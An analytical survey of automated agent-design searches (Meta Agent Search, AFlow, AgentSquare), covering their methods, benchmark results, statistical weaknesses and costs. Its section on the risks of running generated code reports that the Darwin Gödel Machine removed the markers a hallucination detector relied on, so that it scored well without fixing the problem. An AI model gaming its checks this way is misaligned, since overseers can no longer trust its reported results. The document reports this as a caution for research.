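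The search keeps an archive of programs and their scores. The archive usually starts with five hand-designed agents: chain of thought (reason before answering), an ensemble of chain-of-thought answers, Self-Refine, a debate, and a method that collects deliberately varied answers. For some benchmarks, Hu and colleagues added two more, one that first considers general principles and one that picks an expert role.

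1. The meta-agent reads a description of the task, the framework code, a list of common coding mistakes and the whole archive. The prompt asks for an "interestingly new" agent and suggests drawing on the academic literature. The meta-agent replies with its reasoning, a name and the code.
2. It reviews its proposal twice. The first review asks whether the design really differs from those in the archive, and looks for bugs and possible improvements. The second goes back over the list of common mistakes.
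3. The search runs the program on validation tasks. If the program crashes, the meta-agent reads the error message and attempts a repair, up to five times.
4. The program joins the archive with its score, and the next iteration begins.

ADAS also keeps weak programs in the archive, because later programs may reuse their ideas. In a run on ARC, a set of coloured-grid puzzles, the third iteration produced an agent that generated several answers, refined them and combined the best. Iterations 5, 11 and 12 added varied feedback, expert reviewers and imitation of human comments. The run's best agent used all of these techniques.

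### Results from 2024

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. Hu and colleagues used puzzles from the easy public set with grids no larger than 5×5, 20 for validation and 60 for testing, with five attempts at each. GPT-4o served as the meta-agent and the cheaper GPT-3.5 as the executor. After 25 iterations, the best agent solved 41 of the 300 test attempts (13.7%), compared with 24 (8.0%) for the best hand-designed agent. They ranked the discovered agents by test accuracy, so the 13.7% probably overstates the best agent's accuracy somewhat.

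They also ran 30 iterations on each of four question-answering benchmarks, with the same two models. DROP tests reading comprehension and is scored by F1, which gives partial credit. MGSM has school mathematics problems in several languages, MMLU covers general knowledge, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. The table gives test scores, with searches that began with an empty archive in the last column.

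| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Prompt optimisation (OPRO) | Meta Agent Search | Meta Agent Search, empty archive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 65.8 | 69.1 | 79.4 | 73.9 |
| MGSM | 39.0 | 30.6 | 53.4 | 67.5 |
| MMLU | 65.9 | 67.6 | 69.6 | 68.5 |
| GPQA | 31.6 | 32.9 | 34.6 | 32.7 |

The 95% confidence intervals are about ±1 point on DROP and ±3 on the other benchmarks, so the gains on DROP and MGSM are clear, but those on MMLU and GPQA could be due to chance. Hu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 often lacked the knowledge needed for MMLU and GPQA, which no arrangement of calls could supply. The intervals account for the sampling of test questions but not for randomness in the search, so a second search on MGSM might have found an agent that scored well above or below 53.4.

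Some of the agents also worked on tasks they were not designed for. The best MGSM agent scored 69.5% on GSM8K, compared with 43.6% for the best hand-designed agent. On a harder version of GSM8K, the scores were 31.2% and 18.0%. The top three MGSM agents also beat every hand-designed agent on DROP, scoring 70.4 to 71.9. On MMLU they scored between 62.4% and 67.0%, a range that includes the best hand-designed agent's score. On GPQA all three scored slightly below the best hand-designed agent.

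Transfer to other models was uneven as well. One ARC agent from the GPT-3.5 search scored 37.0% with GPT-4o and 48.3% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 23.0% and 39.3% for the best hand-designed agent. The other two transferred agents scored 38.7% and 39.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, about the same as the best hand-designed agent. The agent that transferred best had ranked only third with GPT-3.5. It used simpler feedback and more rounds of refinement, so Hu and colleagues suspected that GPT-3.5 needed elaborate feedback because it was poor at judging answers.

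The hand-designed agents may have been easy to beat. Chain of thought with GPT-3.5 scored 34.9% on GSM8K in these experiments. The DSPy program that also just asked GPT-3.5 to reason before answering scored 72.4% with worked examples in its prompt, slightly more than the best discovered agent. The two studies used different test questions and possibly different versions of GPT-3.5, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable. But such a large gap suggests that the lack of examples in the prompts, or the required JSON format, lowered the baseline scores. The results also come from the models available in 2024. Madžar and Mekterović describe the reasoning benchmarks in this line of work as nearly saturated, which leaves little room for a better workflow to raise scores.

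### Could the search discover any agent?

Hu and colleagues write that searching in code "theoretically" allows the discovery of any possible agentic system. Turing completeness guarantees that a program exists for every workflow, but it doesn't make the meta-agent likely to write that program in 30 attempts.

A simple bound makes the difference concrete. Take some particular workflow W, and let q_t be the highest probability that the meta-agent proposes it in round t, whatever the archive contains by then. Over T rounds,

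$$P(W \text{ is proposed}) \;\leq\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} q_t$$

This bound doesn't require the rounds to be independent, so it applies even though each proposal depends on the earlier ones. If q_t never exceeds 0.001, the search has at most a 3% chance of proposing W in 30 rounds. The archive is meant to raise these probabilities. If ideas from the first 20 rounds lifted q_t to 0.05 for the last ten, the bound would rise to 52%. So the search may have a realistic chance of proposing a workflow only if useful intermediate designs turn up early.

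The starting archive affects which designs the search finds. On MGSM, the search that began with an empty archive found an agent that scored 67.5%, 14 points above the one from the seeded search. Hu and colleagues suggest that the search explored more varied designs without familiar patterns to follow. On DROP, the seeded search did better by 5.5 points. Each setting has only one reported score, so some of either difference may be luck. The search with an empty archive still used the same framework, which encourages programs built from role-playing model calls, and the same advice to look to the literature. The framework for these runs didn't offer a search engine or a choice of executors, both of which Hu and colleagues leave to future work.

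The example agents in the paper make little use of the freedom code gives. The "Multi-Step Peer Review Agent" has four experts answer a question, criticise one another and revise their answers, and then a final call produces the answer. It always makes the same 21 calls, so a plain DAG could represent it. The "Verified Multimodal Agent" is a chain of three calls: the model describes the problem as a picture, checks the description and then solves the problem. The "Divide and Conquer Agent" goes beyond a fixed DAG because it makes one call for each sub-problem the model lists. Three examples can't represent every program in the archives, but they look like recombinations of published techniques, in line with the prompt's instructions.

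Using one model as the meta-agent narrows the range further. *Diversity over Scale* (2026) notes that even methods that sample more varied proposals, or restart a stalled conversation, still draw on a single model's training and tendencies. It proposes using a mixture of models in every round instead. El, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2025), in *Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design*, found that the agents from such searches often succeed and fail on the same questions. Gideoni and colleagues call the open-endedness of current systems "confined" because people still set the parts of the problem that affect performance most, such as its formulation and how to score candidates.

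Meta Agent Search also keeps its meta-agent fixed. Its three creators later worked with others to test an alternative in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent that edits its own code, so that getting better at programming can also make it better at improving itself. In 80 iterations, its score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software projects, rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. In a control version that imitated ADAS, the original agent made all the changes, and the gains soon tapered off. This is some evidence that a fixed meta-agent limits a search over code, though each SWE-bench run took about two weeks, and the full system also kept fixed rules for choosing which agent to modify. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, make the procedure for modification editable as well. *Self-Improvements in Modern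 Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its own tools while it works on a task.

### What the freedom costs

An open design space includes many programs that crash. Meta Agent Search spends part of its effort preventing and fixing these crashes, using its list of common mistakes, second review and repairs. A repaired candidate can need another run, and Gideoni and colleagues count up to 90 evaluations in a search of 30 iterations.

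A program that runs but does something silly is harder to catch. The best ARC agent collects comments from a simulated human reviewer and from experts on efficiency, readability and simplicity, then combines them to guide its revisions. To remove repetition, it processes the combined text like this:

```python
' '.join(set(feedback.split()))
```

This splits the feedback into words, keeps one copy of each and joins them in arbitrary order. For example, "check the grid size and check the colours" might become "size colours the and check grid". The executor then uses these scrambled words to revise its solution. Hu and colleagues call the agent's feedback mechanism sophisticated and present it as the culmination of the search. But the agent also draws five candidate solutions, tests them on the puzzle's examples and discards those that solve none, and these steps may account for much of its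 success. The paper reports no experiment without the reviewers, so we can't tell how much their feedback contributes.

Unlike GPTSwarm, the ADAS search has no fixed parts to compare across runs, only one score for each program. The meta-agent has to infer from the code and a noisy score which ideas made a program good. With 128 validation questions, as for DROP, MGSM and MMLU, an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of about 4 points, so the meta-agent may draw lessons from an archived design that scored well by luck. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation is expensive and "misses a lot of information". They suggest that a future meta-agent read detailed logs of each run.

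The score does not penalise programs for growing. The best ARC agent can make 41 model calls for one puzzle, while chain of thought makes one. Hu and colleagues optimised only for performance and left cost and speed for later work, so their comparisons partly favour agents that use more compute. A full search cost about 500 dollars on ARC and 300 on each of the other benchmarks, mostly for running the candidates. The archive also grows, which lengthens the meta-agent's prompt. El and colleagues found that showing the meta-agent every earlier design worked worse than showing it none. Program growth also weakens the claim that code is easy to inspect, because Madžar and Mekterović observe that evolved programs remain nominally readable but gradually accumulate opaque control flow.

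### The risks of running generated code

A search over graphs with fixed nodes can only rearrange operations that a person has approved. Meta Agent Search executes whatever Python the meta-agent writes, which could include code that deletes files, sends data over a network or calls a paid service in an endless loop. Hu and colleagues thought overtly malicious code was highly unlikely with the models they used, but warned that generated code could still be destructive because a model's ability or alignment is limited. They ran all generated code in isolated containers, inspected it by hand for harmful behaviour and put a warning in the public release.

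Users of the release must provide most of this protection themselves. The ADAS code repository includes a warning that the software executes "untrusted model-generated code" and that users accept the risk. Under its setup instructions, users create an ordinary Python environment, store an OpenAI key in their shell and start the search, all without a container. Anyone who follows these instructions literally gives the generated programs access to the key and to any files the user can open.

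Inspection by hand prevents damage only if it comes before execution, but an automated search writes, runs and repairs programs without a natural pause for a person to read them. El and colleagues note that such systems are hard to audit or control before deployment. A reader can also easily miss a fault in a short program, as the jumbled feedback in the best ARC agent shows. That fault was harmless, but a security flaw might be just as easy to miss.

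Hu and colleagues argue that publishing the work did more good than harm, partly because it showed that anyone with access to a model's API can build such a search without special hardware. They also think automated design could improve safety by producing explicit workflows that people can check. For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang, Hu and colleagues set strict time limits, restricted network access, and recorded which agent produced each change so that a reviewer could trace a bad modification to its origin.

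Containers and time limits protect the host computer, but they don't stop a program from gaming its score. Madžar and Mekterović recount an experiment in which the Darwin Gödel Machine was asked to reduce false statements about its use of tools. It removed the markers that the detector relied on, and so scored well without solving the problem. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that if a benchmark leaves out safety or robustness, self-modification could amplify misaligned behaviour over generations.

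## AFlow: code built from ready-made operators

AFlow (Zhang et al., 2024) writes workflows in Python, as Meta Agent Search does. But its meta-agent has a small library of blocks, called operators, and edits an existing workflow in each round instead of writing a new program.

### Defining the space and shrinking it

AFlow's general formulation gives each node a model M, a prompt P, a temperature τ and an output format F, and joins the nodes by edges E. If 𝓔 is the set of possible edge structures, the design space is

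$$S = \{(\mathcal{N}, E) \mid E \in \mathcal{E}\}, \qquad \mathcal{N} = \{N(M, \tau, P, F)\}$$

Each edge is the code that handles one call's output before the next call, and it may include a loop, a condition or a calculation.

Zhang and colleagues fix the model, temperature and format, so the search changes only the prompts and the code. They also supply operators, written O, which package common steps:

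$$S_{\text{AFlow}} = \{(P_1,\dots,P_n,\, E,\, O_1,\dots,O_n)\}$$

| Operator | What it does |
|---|---|
| Generate | Writes an answer or a piece of code |
| Format | Puts a solution into the required form |
| Review and Revise | Criticises a solution, then rewrites it |
| Ensemble | Shows the model several solutions and asks for the letter of the best one |
| Test | Runs a program on public tests and has the model repair it if it fails, up to three times |
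| Programmer | Writes and runs Python for the problem, with up to three attempts |
| Custom | Makes one model call with a prompt that the meta-agent writes |

The operators exclude almost nothing from the search space, because the meta-agent can still use Custom calls and ordinary Python to build nearly any arrangement of calls to one model. They raise the chance p that a proposal is good, because adding a working test-and-repair loop now takes one line. The fixed settings do exclude some workflows. For example, AFlow can't draft with a cheap model and check with an expensive one, or raise the temperature for a step that needs variety.

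### The tree search

Monte Carlo tree search, best known from game-playing programs, builds a tree of possible positions and mostly explores the branches that have done well so far. In AFlow's variant, each node is a complete workflow, and each edge is an edit that turns one workflow into another.

Before the search, AFlow sets aside 20% of the questions for validation and runs a blank template on them five times. It keeps the questions whose scores vary most, since a question that every run gets right can't separate good workflows from bad ones. Each round of the search then has four steps.

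1. **Selection.** AFlow picks a parent from the three best workflows so far and the blank template.
2. **Expansion.** The meta-agent reads the parent's code, the record of earlier edits to it, and logs that compare its answers with the correct ones. It then proposes one modification.
3. **Evaluation.** AFlow runs the new workflow five times on the validation set and averages the scores.
4. **Return of experience.** AFlow stores the edit, the score and whether the edit helped in the parent's record, where the meta-agent will see them if it returns to that parent.

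The search ends after 20 rounds, or earlier if the top three workflows stay the same for five rounds.

With n candidates, of which candidate i has score sᵢ and the best has score s_max, the probability of selecting i as the parent is

$$P(i) = \lambda\,\frac{1}{n} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\exp(\alpha(s_i - s_{\max}))}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}\exp(\alpha(s_j - s_{\max}))}$$

The first term gives all candidates equal weight, and the second gives more weight to those with higher scores. If the three best workflows score 55, 53 and 52 and the blank template scores 49, AFlow with λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4 selects them with probabilities of about 48%, 25%, 18% and 9%. The blank template always has at least a 5% chance of being selected, so the search can start afresh if its current line of edits stops producing improvements.

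These figures assume that scores run from 0 to 100. If they run from 0 to 1, as in the search log that Zhang and colleagues print, the same formula gives every candidate a chance between 24.7% and 25.2%, so the scores affect little besides which workflows make the top three. The pseudocode in their appendix also swaps the two constants, which on the 0-to-100 scale would cut the leader's chance from 48% to 34%. Anyone who reimplements AFlow from the paper has to decide which scale and which order of constants to use.

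AFlow keeps little of standard Monte Carlo tree search. The standard algorithm walks down from the root, counts how often it has visited each branch and passes each result up to every ancestor. AFlow picks from a short ranked list, doesn't use visit counts in its selection rule and returns experience only to the parent. It may be more accurate to call it an evolutionary search with a memory of past edits. HarnessFlow, a later system, also uses a tree search, but over the whole program around a model.

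### From a blank template to a finished workflow

On GSM8K, the school mathematics problems, the search began with a single model call that had no prompt of its own. Four edits led to the best workflow:

| Round | Edit | Validation score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Blank template | 85.9% |
| 2 | Add Ensemble | 88.7% |
| 3 | Add a check with Programmer | 91.6% |
| 8 | Ask for the final answer as a bare number | 93.3% |
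| 10 | Ask the model to check each step | 93.5% |

Other rounds lowered accuracy. In round 5 the meta-agent added a review step that changed answers without reasoning about them, and in round 14 it added a step that rephrased the problem and put too much emphasis on the word "discount". The search then went back to better parents.

In shortened form, the final workflow is:

```python
async def solve(problem):
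    drafts = [await custom(problem, SOLVE_PROMPT) for _ in range(5)]
    best = await ensemble(drafts, problem)
    check = await programmer(problem, analysis=best)
    if check['output']:
        return check['output']
    return best
```

This workflow makes seven to nine model calls and has two weaknesses. The first is that the ensemble has little variety to choose from. All five drafts use the same prompt, and Zhang and colleagues ran the executor, GPT-4o-mini, at temperature 0, where a model gives nearly the same reply each time. The search couldn't raise the temperature. The second weakness is in the last three lines, which seem meant to fall back on the ensemble's answer when the Programmer operator fails. As printed in the appendix, that operator returns the text "error" after three failed attempts, and Python treats any non-empty text as true. The workflow would then give "error"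 as its answer and discard a solution that might have been correct. Such failures must have been rare, given the score, but they show that a meta-agent can still connect working operators incorrectly.

The log of a search on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, shows how noisy the feedback was. Every score is a multiple of 1/595, which fits five runs on 119 questions. The edit from round 2 to round 3 counted as a success because it raised the score from 52.4% to 52.8%, or two more correct answers out of 595. Starting from the round 2 program, the meta-agent proposed adding an ensemble three times in almost the same words, and the three versions scored 52.8%, 52.4% and 47.2%. Either the implementations differed in ways the descriptions leave out, or much of the difference was luck. The stored experience was meant to prevent such repetition but didn't here. At least three of the 20 rounds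 scored zero, probably because the program crashed.

### Results with GPT-4o-mini in 2024

Zhang and colleagues tested AFlow on six benchmarks, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the meta-agent and GPT-4o-mini as the executor. One of the benchmarks, MBPP, is a set of short Python programming tasks. For MATH, they used 617 problems from the hardest level. Self-consistency takes five reasoned answers and returns the most common one. The table shows test scores averaged over three runs.

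| Benchmark | Single call | Self-consistency | ADAS | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA | 68.1 | 68.9 | 64.5 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 76.6 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 82.4 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 53.4 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 90.8 | 93.5 |
| MATH | 48.6 | 50.4 | 35.4 | 56.2 |
| Average | 72.8 | 76.0 | 67.2 | 80.3 |

Self-consistency had the highest average of the six hand-designed methods. AFlow beat it by 4.3 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of 5.7%. The 19.5% improvement over ADAS is also relative and corresponds to 13.1 points.

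AFlow's largest gains over self-consistency came on MBPP (9.8 points) and MATH (5.8), where its best workflows run code. The MBPP workflow writes three programs, picks one, runs it on a test and asks for a repair if it fails. MBPP has no separate public tests, so Zhang and colleagues gave the Test operator the first test case of each problem, which is presumably also used for scoring. Part of the MBPP gain therefore comes from test results that prompt-only methods don't have, and a person could have obtained that part without a search by adding the test by hand.

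Another part comes from learning what the grader accepts. The best HotPotQA workflow generates three answers, picks one and shortens it to a name or short phrase. This helps because the benchmark scores each answer by its overlap with a short reference answer. On MATH, the meta-agent inferred from the logs that final answers should go inside a LaTeX box, although it was not given the scoring rule. Learning to fit the grader is useful in practice, but it is a different skill from finding a better way to reason.

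The workflows were also cheap to run. On the HumanEval test set, the workflow found with GPT-4o-mini cost 5 cents, compared with 18 cents for self-consistency and 2 cents for single calls. When DeepSeek-V2.5 ran that workflow, it matched a single call to GPT-4o, at 93.9%, for 4.55% of the price. These costs exclude the search. Workflows also suited the model they were found with. One found with DeepSeek-V2.5 scored 90.8% when run with GPT-4o-mini, below the 94.7% of the workflow found with GPT-4o-mini and the 91.6% of self-consistency.

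### What the comparison with ADAS cannot show

ADAS scored below a single model call on five of the six benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to its search. They argue that the meta-agent keeps exploring without improving any one design because its prompt holds a growing archive of programs labeled only by order and score.

Their example is the best ADAS workflow for HotPotQA, which makes 14 calls. Three experts answer the question, and then two rounds of revision follow. In each round, an ordinary model call is told to retrieve facts from a knowledge base that doesn't exist, so the executor has to recall the facts or make them up. Another call verifies them, and the three experts revise their answers. After both rounds, a last call combines everything. AFlow's five-call workflow for the same benchmark scored nine points higher.

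The example supports their diagnosis, but the experiment doesn't test it. Both systems write workflows as code, so their scores can't show whether code is better or worse than a graph. The scores also don't isolate the value of operators, because the two systems differ in many other ways. AFlow edits one parent with a record of its past edits, while ADAS writes a new program after reading a list of old ones. AFlow also reads logs of wrong answers and runs each candidate five times on questions chosen for their variability. AFlow ran for 20 rounds and ADAS for 30, though this should have favoured ADAS. Isolating the effect of operators would require running the same search with and without them, several times on each of several benchmarks.

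The ADAS scores also look low, because ADAS normally starts its archive with simple agents such as chain of thought and could have returned one of those. The comparison may have set ADAS up poorly. In a later replication, ADAS scored above AFlow.

### What the operators contribute

Zhang and colleagues ran one search on GSM8K without the operators. The meta-agent had only Custom calls, and its best workflow still reached 93.1%, against 93.5% for the full system. They conclude that operators help the search find better workflows sooner, but that AFlow can work without them.

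GSM8K was a poor benchmark for this test. A single call already scored 92.7%, so the operators could account for less than a point of improvement. AFlow uses GSM8K because its size makes small differences more reliable, which is reasonable, but 0.4 points is only about four questions if the test questions came from the usual set of 1,319. On MBPP or MATH, where the operators run code that a Custom call can't, removing them might have lowered the score much more.

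Without operators, AFlow found a workflow that solves each problem by algebra, with a diagram and by estimation, then asks the model to compare the three answers. Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the search had reinvented the ensemble, but AFlow's standard instructions to the meta-agent recommend ensembles by name and explain how to build one. If they kept those instructions for the ablation, the meta-agent was following advice. The result would then be weaker evidence of discovery than of human design entering through the prompt instead of the operator library.

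For specialised tasks, a person may have to supply more operators. *VFlow* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2025) adapted AFlow to Verilog, a language for describing digital circuits. It kept the selection formula and added operators that check syntax, run a circuit simulator, compare its output with the expected signals, optimise the circuit and assemble modules into larger designs. Searching over prompts alone could not have added the simulator. On the two parts of a standard benchmark, VFlow's first attempts were correct 84.3% and 82.8% of the time, compared with 56.7% and 46.6% for direct calls to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. PromptV, a hand-designed system, reached 75.7% and 79.3%. VFlow also chose among several models, so its lead over PromptV combines the effects of the operators, the search and the choice of model.

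### The convergence claim

An appendix to the AFlow paper states that the search reaches optimal performance in a finite number of rounds under three conditions: the score is bounded, the edits keep workflows valid, and the meta-agent has a non-zero probability of generating an improvement. Zhang and colleagues give no proof or convergence rate, and the stated conditions are too weak to guarantee this result.

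Suppose the probability of an improvement is 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the next, then 1/16, and so on. It is never zero, but the probabilities add up to 1/2, so the search has at least an even chance of never improving. The probabilities could shrink this way if the meta-agent runs out of useful edits to propose. The third condition may fail outright, since the AFlow experiments also used Claude at temperature 0, where an edit that isn't the model's first choice may have almost no chance of appearing.

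A valid version needs stronger assumptions. Let ε be a fixed minimum probability that an edit to the best workflow improves it, for as long as improvement is possible, and suppose that scores contain no noise and that at most L improvements are possible. The selection formula gives the best of n candidates a chance of at least 1/n, so each round improves the best score with a probability of at least ε/n, and

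$$\mathbb{E}[\text{rounds to the best score}] \;\leq\; \frac{L\,n}{\varepsilon}$$

In the MATH search, the blank template got 58 of the 119 questions right on average, which leaves at most 61 improvements if each question is scored only as right or wrong. With four candidates and ε = 0.1, the bound is 2,440 rounds, while AFlow runs 20. The bound is very loose because one edit can fix several questions at once, but it shows that even a correct theorem of this kind would give no guarantee for a search of realistic length. Also, because scores are noisy, the workflow with the best validation score might not be the best one.

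### Mining the workflows that a search throws away

AFlow evaluates up to 20 workflows and returns one. Researchers can also learn from the rest, because workflows built from the same operators can be compared part by part. Cadet, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared 28,568 workflows this way in *Mining the Design Space of Multi-Agent Workflows* to find which features of a program predict its score.

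They replaced AFlow's operators with six communication patterns. In Star, several workers answer separately and an aggregator combines their answers. In SharedMemory, the workers take turns adding to one document. In Debate, each worker reads the others' proposals and revises its own. A fourth pattern adds a coordinator to Star, a fifth adds a moderator to Debate, and the sixth, Sequential, is a chain of single calls. GPT-5.4 proposed edits to the workflows, and GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.4-nano executed them, with at most 20 calls per run and no tools. The tasks were logic, number and path puzzles that a program can mark as right or wrong, and every workflow for a given puzzle and difficulty was tested on the same 20 instances.

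The 1,701 completed searches produced 34,020 candidates. Only 3% of them could not run, usually because a prompt was missing or misnamed. This is good evidence that a 2026 meta-agent can reliably write code from ready-made blocks. Running all the workflows of one search cost about $2.56, not counting the meta-agent. Cadet and colleagues then dropped four sliding-tile puzzles that no workflow ever solved, which left 26 kinds of puzzle.

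A language-model agent searched for features that predict a workflow's score. In each of 300 trials, it could revise a script that extracts features from the workflow's code and prompts. The script then fits a statistical model to the scores, with a penalty for every feature used. Cadet and colleagues kept whole searches together when they split the data, because workflows from one search descend from each other. They tested the resulting hypotheses on searches the agent had never seen, using the 13 puzzles whose scores were predictable enough.

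Features of the workflow code, together with the puzzle's type and difficulty, explained 52% of the variance in validation scores. Adding prompt features raised this to 64%. Three findings held up on the unseen searches. The differences below are medians across puzzles, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Feature | Original searches | Unseen searches |
|---|---|---|
| Workflow begins with Star | −0.036 | −0.045 |
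| Workflow contains SharedMemory | +0.072 | +0.135 |
| Prompts longer than the puzzle's median | +0.073 | +0.118 |

Prompts with more placeholders, the slots where a program inserts the problem or earlier answers, were also associated with higher scores. Prompt wording affected scores about as much as the communication pattern did, so an experiment that compares graphs or operators but neglects the prompts could easily attribute to the graphs or operators a difference that the prompts caused.

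The SharedMemory result looks stronger on the unseen searches only because three puzzles had too few workflows to test there. On the other ten puzzles, the median in the original searches was already 0.138. The figure compares workflows that contain SharedMemory with all those that don't, although Cadet and colleagues describe the result as SharedMemory beating debate. In a direct comparison, workflows with SharedMemory averaged 0.23 and those with Debate averaged 0.18. The SharedMemory workflows also cost 25 cents per set of 20 puzzles, against 13 cents for the Debate workflows, so extra computation may explain some of the difference.

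These features were not assigned at random, so the search itself can create misleading patterns. The feature-mining agent at first used the round number as a predictor, which worked because later workflows descend from better parents. Cadet and colleagues hid the round number from the agent, but this doesn't remove its influence. If prompts tend to grow during a search, long prompts will go with high scores even if length has no effect. Cadet and colleagues don't claim that length itself raises scores. Changing only the prompts, or only the first operator, in finished workflows would test whether these features affect scores. Such swaps would be easy to make with blocks that have fixed interfaces.

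## AgentSquare: four interchangeable modules

*AgentSquare* (Shang, Li and colleagues, 2024) builds agents from larger blocks than AFlow's operators, which are small steps that a program can call anywhere. An agent has four fixed slots, for planning, reasoning, tool use and memory, and the search chooses a module for each slot or leaves it empty.

### Fixed interfaces

Each slot has an interface that sets what a module receives and what it must return.

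| Module | Receives | Returns |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | The task and any feedback from earlier attempts | A list of sub-tasks |
| Reasoning | One sub-task and any feedback | A solution, which the agent turns into an action |
| Tool use | A problem that came up during reasoning, and a list of tools | The most suitable tool |
| Memory | The current observation and the stored records | Updated records, or the relevant ones |

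The loop around the modules is fixed too. The planner splits up the task, and the reasoner works through the sub-tasks in order, using the tool and memory modules. If the agent gets stuck, the planner revises the plan and the loop continues until the agent finishes or runs out of attempts.

Since every planner returns the same kind of list, any planner can work with any memory. Shang and colleagues took their first modules from 16 published agents, which gave 1,050 combinations. For example, a search can combine the planner from Voyager, an agent that plays Minecraft, with the memory from Generative Agents, a simulation of people in a small town.

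A library with five versions of each of the four modules has 20 parts, which can be combined into 5⁴ = 625 agents. A sixth version of the planning module would add another 125. Shang and colleagues put the cost of evaluating one simple reasoning agent with GPT-4o at about 60 dollars on ALFWorld, a benchmark of household tasks that agents carry out through text commands. At that price, testing all 625 agents would cost about 37,500 dollars.

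The search could be far cheaper if each module added a fixed amount to the score, whatever the other modules were:

$$s(P,R,T,M) = c + a_P + b_R + d_T + e_M$$

One could then test a single agent, swap in each of the 16 other modules in turn, and work out the remaining 608 scores by addition. Ignoring noise, these 17 tests would be enough and would cost 1,020 dollars.

### Recombination, evolution and prediction

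AgentSquare starts from a random combination and alternates between two phases.

1. **Evolution.** A language model reads the task description, the existing modules and earlier scores, and writes code for new modules. Each new module replaces its counterpart in the current agent. The search runs all the resulting agents, adds the new modules to the library and keeps the best agent.
2. **Recombination.** A language model proposes agents that swap some of the current agent's modules for others in the library. The search doesn't run these. Another model call, the performance predictor, reads descriptions of the modules and the scores of agents tested so far, and estimates each candidate's score. The agent with the highest estimate goes into the next round of evolution.

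The search ends after five rounds without improvement.

On ALFWorld, a prediction costs about 0.025% of a full evaluation, or 1.5 cents if the evaluation costs $60. But there is no performance record for a newly written module, so the search still runs every evolved agent. If each phase proposes five agents, prediction reduces the runs per round from ten to about six, including one to check the recombined agent the predictor chose. Shang and colleagues plot predicted scores against measured ones and describe the match as close, but don't report a correlation.

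### Results and search cost

Shang and colleagues tested AgentSquare on six benchmarks, most of which require many steps. Besides ALFWorld, the benchmarks cover online shopping (WebShop), science experiments (ScienceWorld), tool use (M3ToolEval), trip planning (TravelPlanner) and strategy games (PDDL). The table gives scores with GPT-4o on a scale from 0 to 1. Bayesian search uses a statistical model of past scores to pick the next combination of existing modules.

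| Benchmark | Best hand-designed agent | Random combinations | Bayesian search | ADAS | AgentSquare without evolution | AgentSquare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 0.519 | 0.533 | 0.549 | 0.521 | 0.564 | 0.607 |
| ALFWorld | 0.567 | 0.620 | 0.634 | 0.543 | 0.649 | 0.695 |
| ScienceWorld | 0.776 | 0.704 | 0.749 | 0.754 | 0.736 | 0.781 |
| M3ToolEval | 0.475 | 0.438 | 0.502 | 0.475 | 0.502 | 0.524 |
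| TravelPlanner | 0.540 | 0.563 | 0.537 | 0.373 | 0.577 | 0.583 |
| PDDL | 0.616 | 0.660 | 0.650 | 0.568 | 0.614 | 0.669 |
| Average | 0.582 | 0.586 | 0.604 | 0.539 | 0.607 | 0.643 |

The paper reports an average relative gain of 17.2% over the best hand-designed agents, pooling the results for GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. With GPT-4o alone, the gain is 11.2%, or about 6 points, and on ScienceWorld the lead is only half a point.

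Random search over combinations of existing modules beat the best hand-designed agent on four of the six benchmarks, so the library itself was valuable. Without evolution to create new modules, AgentSquare scored 0.607, barely above Bayesian search at 0.604. Having a language model reason about which modules to combine therefore added little on average, and most of AgentSquare's lead over Bayesian search depended on new modules.

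Shang and colleagues conclude that recombination matters more than evolution, but this depends on one benchmark, TravelPlanner, where the score fell from 0.583 to 0.280 without recombination. Over the other five benchmarks, the average was nearly the same without recombination (0.607) as without evolution (0.613).

ADAS ran for the same number of iterations as AgentSquare, and Shang and colleagues acknowledge that it might need more to search the full space of possible code. It also lacked AgentSquare's library of published modules, so its low scores reflect its starting material as well as its representation.

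A search cost between 189 dollars (WebShop) and 469 dollars (M3ToolEval) with GPT-4o, and between 15 and 89 dollars with GPT-3.5. The ALFWorld search took 15 rounds at about 14 dollars each. This seems inconsistent with 60 dollars per evaluation, since every round runs several agents. Perhaps the search tested candidates on fewer tasks, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

### When a good module stops being good

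The 17-test shortcut works only if a good module still performs well when combined with different modules. *Cognitive Extensions for Dual-Process Language Agents* (Dos Santos and Oliveira, 2026) describes a case where this fails. Dos Santos and Oliveira added two modules to an agent for ScienceWorld. One stores and retrieves past episodes, and the other blocks invalid actions and intervenes when the agent stops making progress.

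On short tasks, memory alone raised the score from 57.7 to 66.4, and the checking module alone raised it to 81.5. Together they scored 80.1, slightly less than the checking module alone and well below the 90.2 expected if the gains were additive. On long tasks, memory alone lowered the score from 50.9 to 47.8, but with the checking module present it made almost no difference (61.6 without memory, 61.7 with it). Dos Santos and Oliveira suggest that checking keeps the agent out of many of the situations where it would have needed memories. They report no confidence intervals, so the smaller differences may be noise, but on short tasks memory clearly didn't produce the same gain when the checking module was present.

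*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection. These components were mostly extra instructions in the prompt. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on HotPotQA, the agent with only tools scored 0.233 over ten repeats. Adding reflection lowered the score to 0.193, and adding structured reasoning without reflection lowered it to 0.215. If these two losses added up, the agent with both additions would score 0.175, but it scored 0.220. The difference is about two standard errors if the runs were independent. But in single runs with a 70-billion-parameter model, adding reflection to tools raised the score from 0.369 to 0.441.

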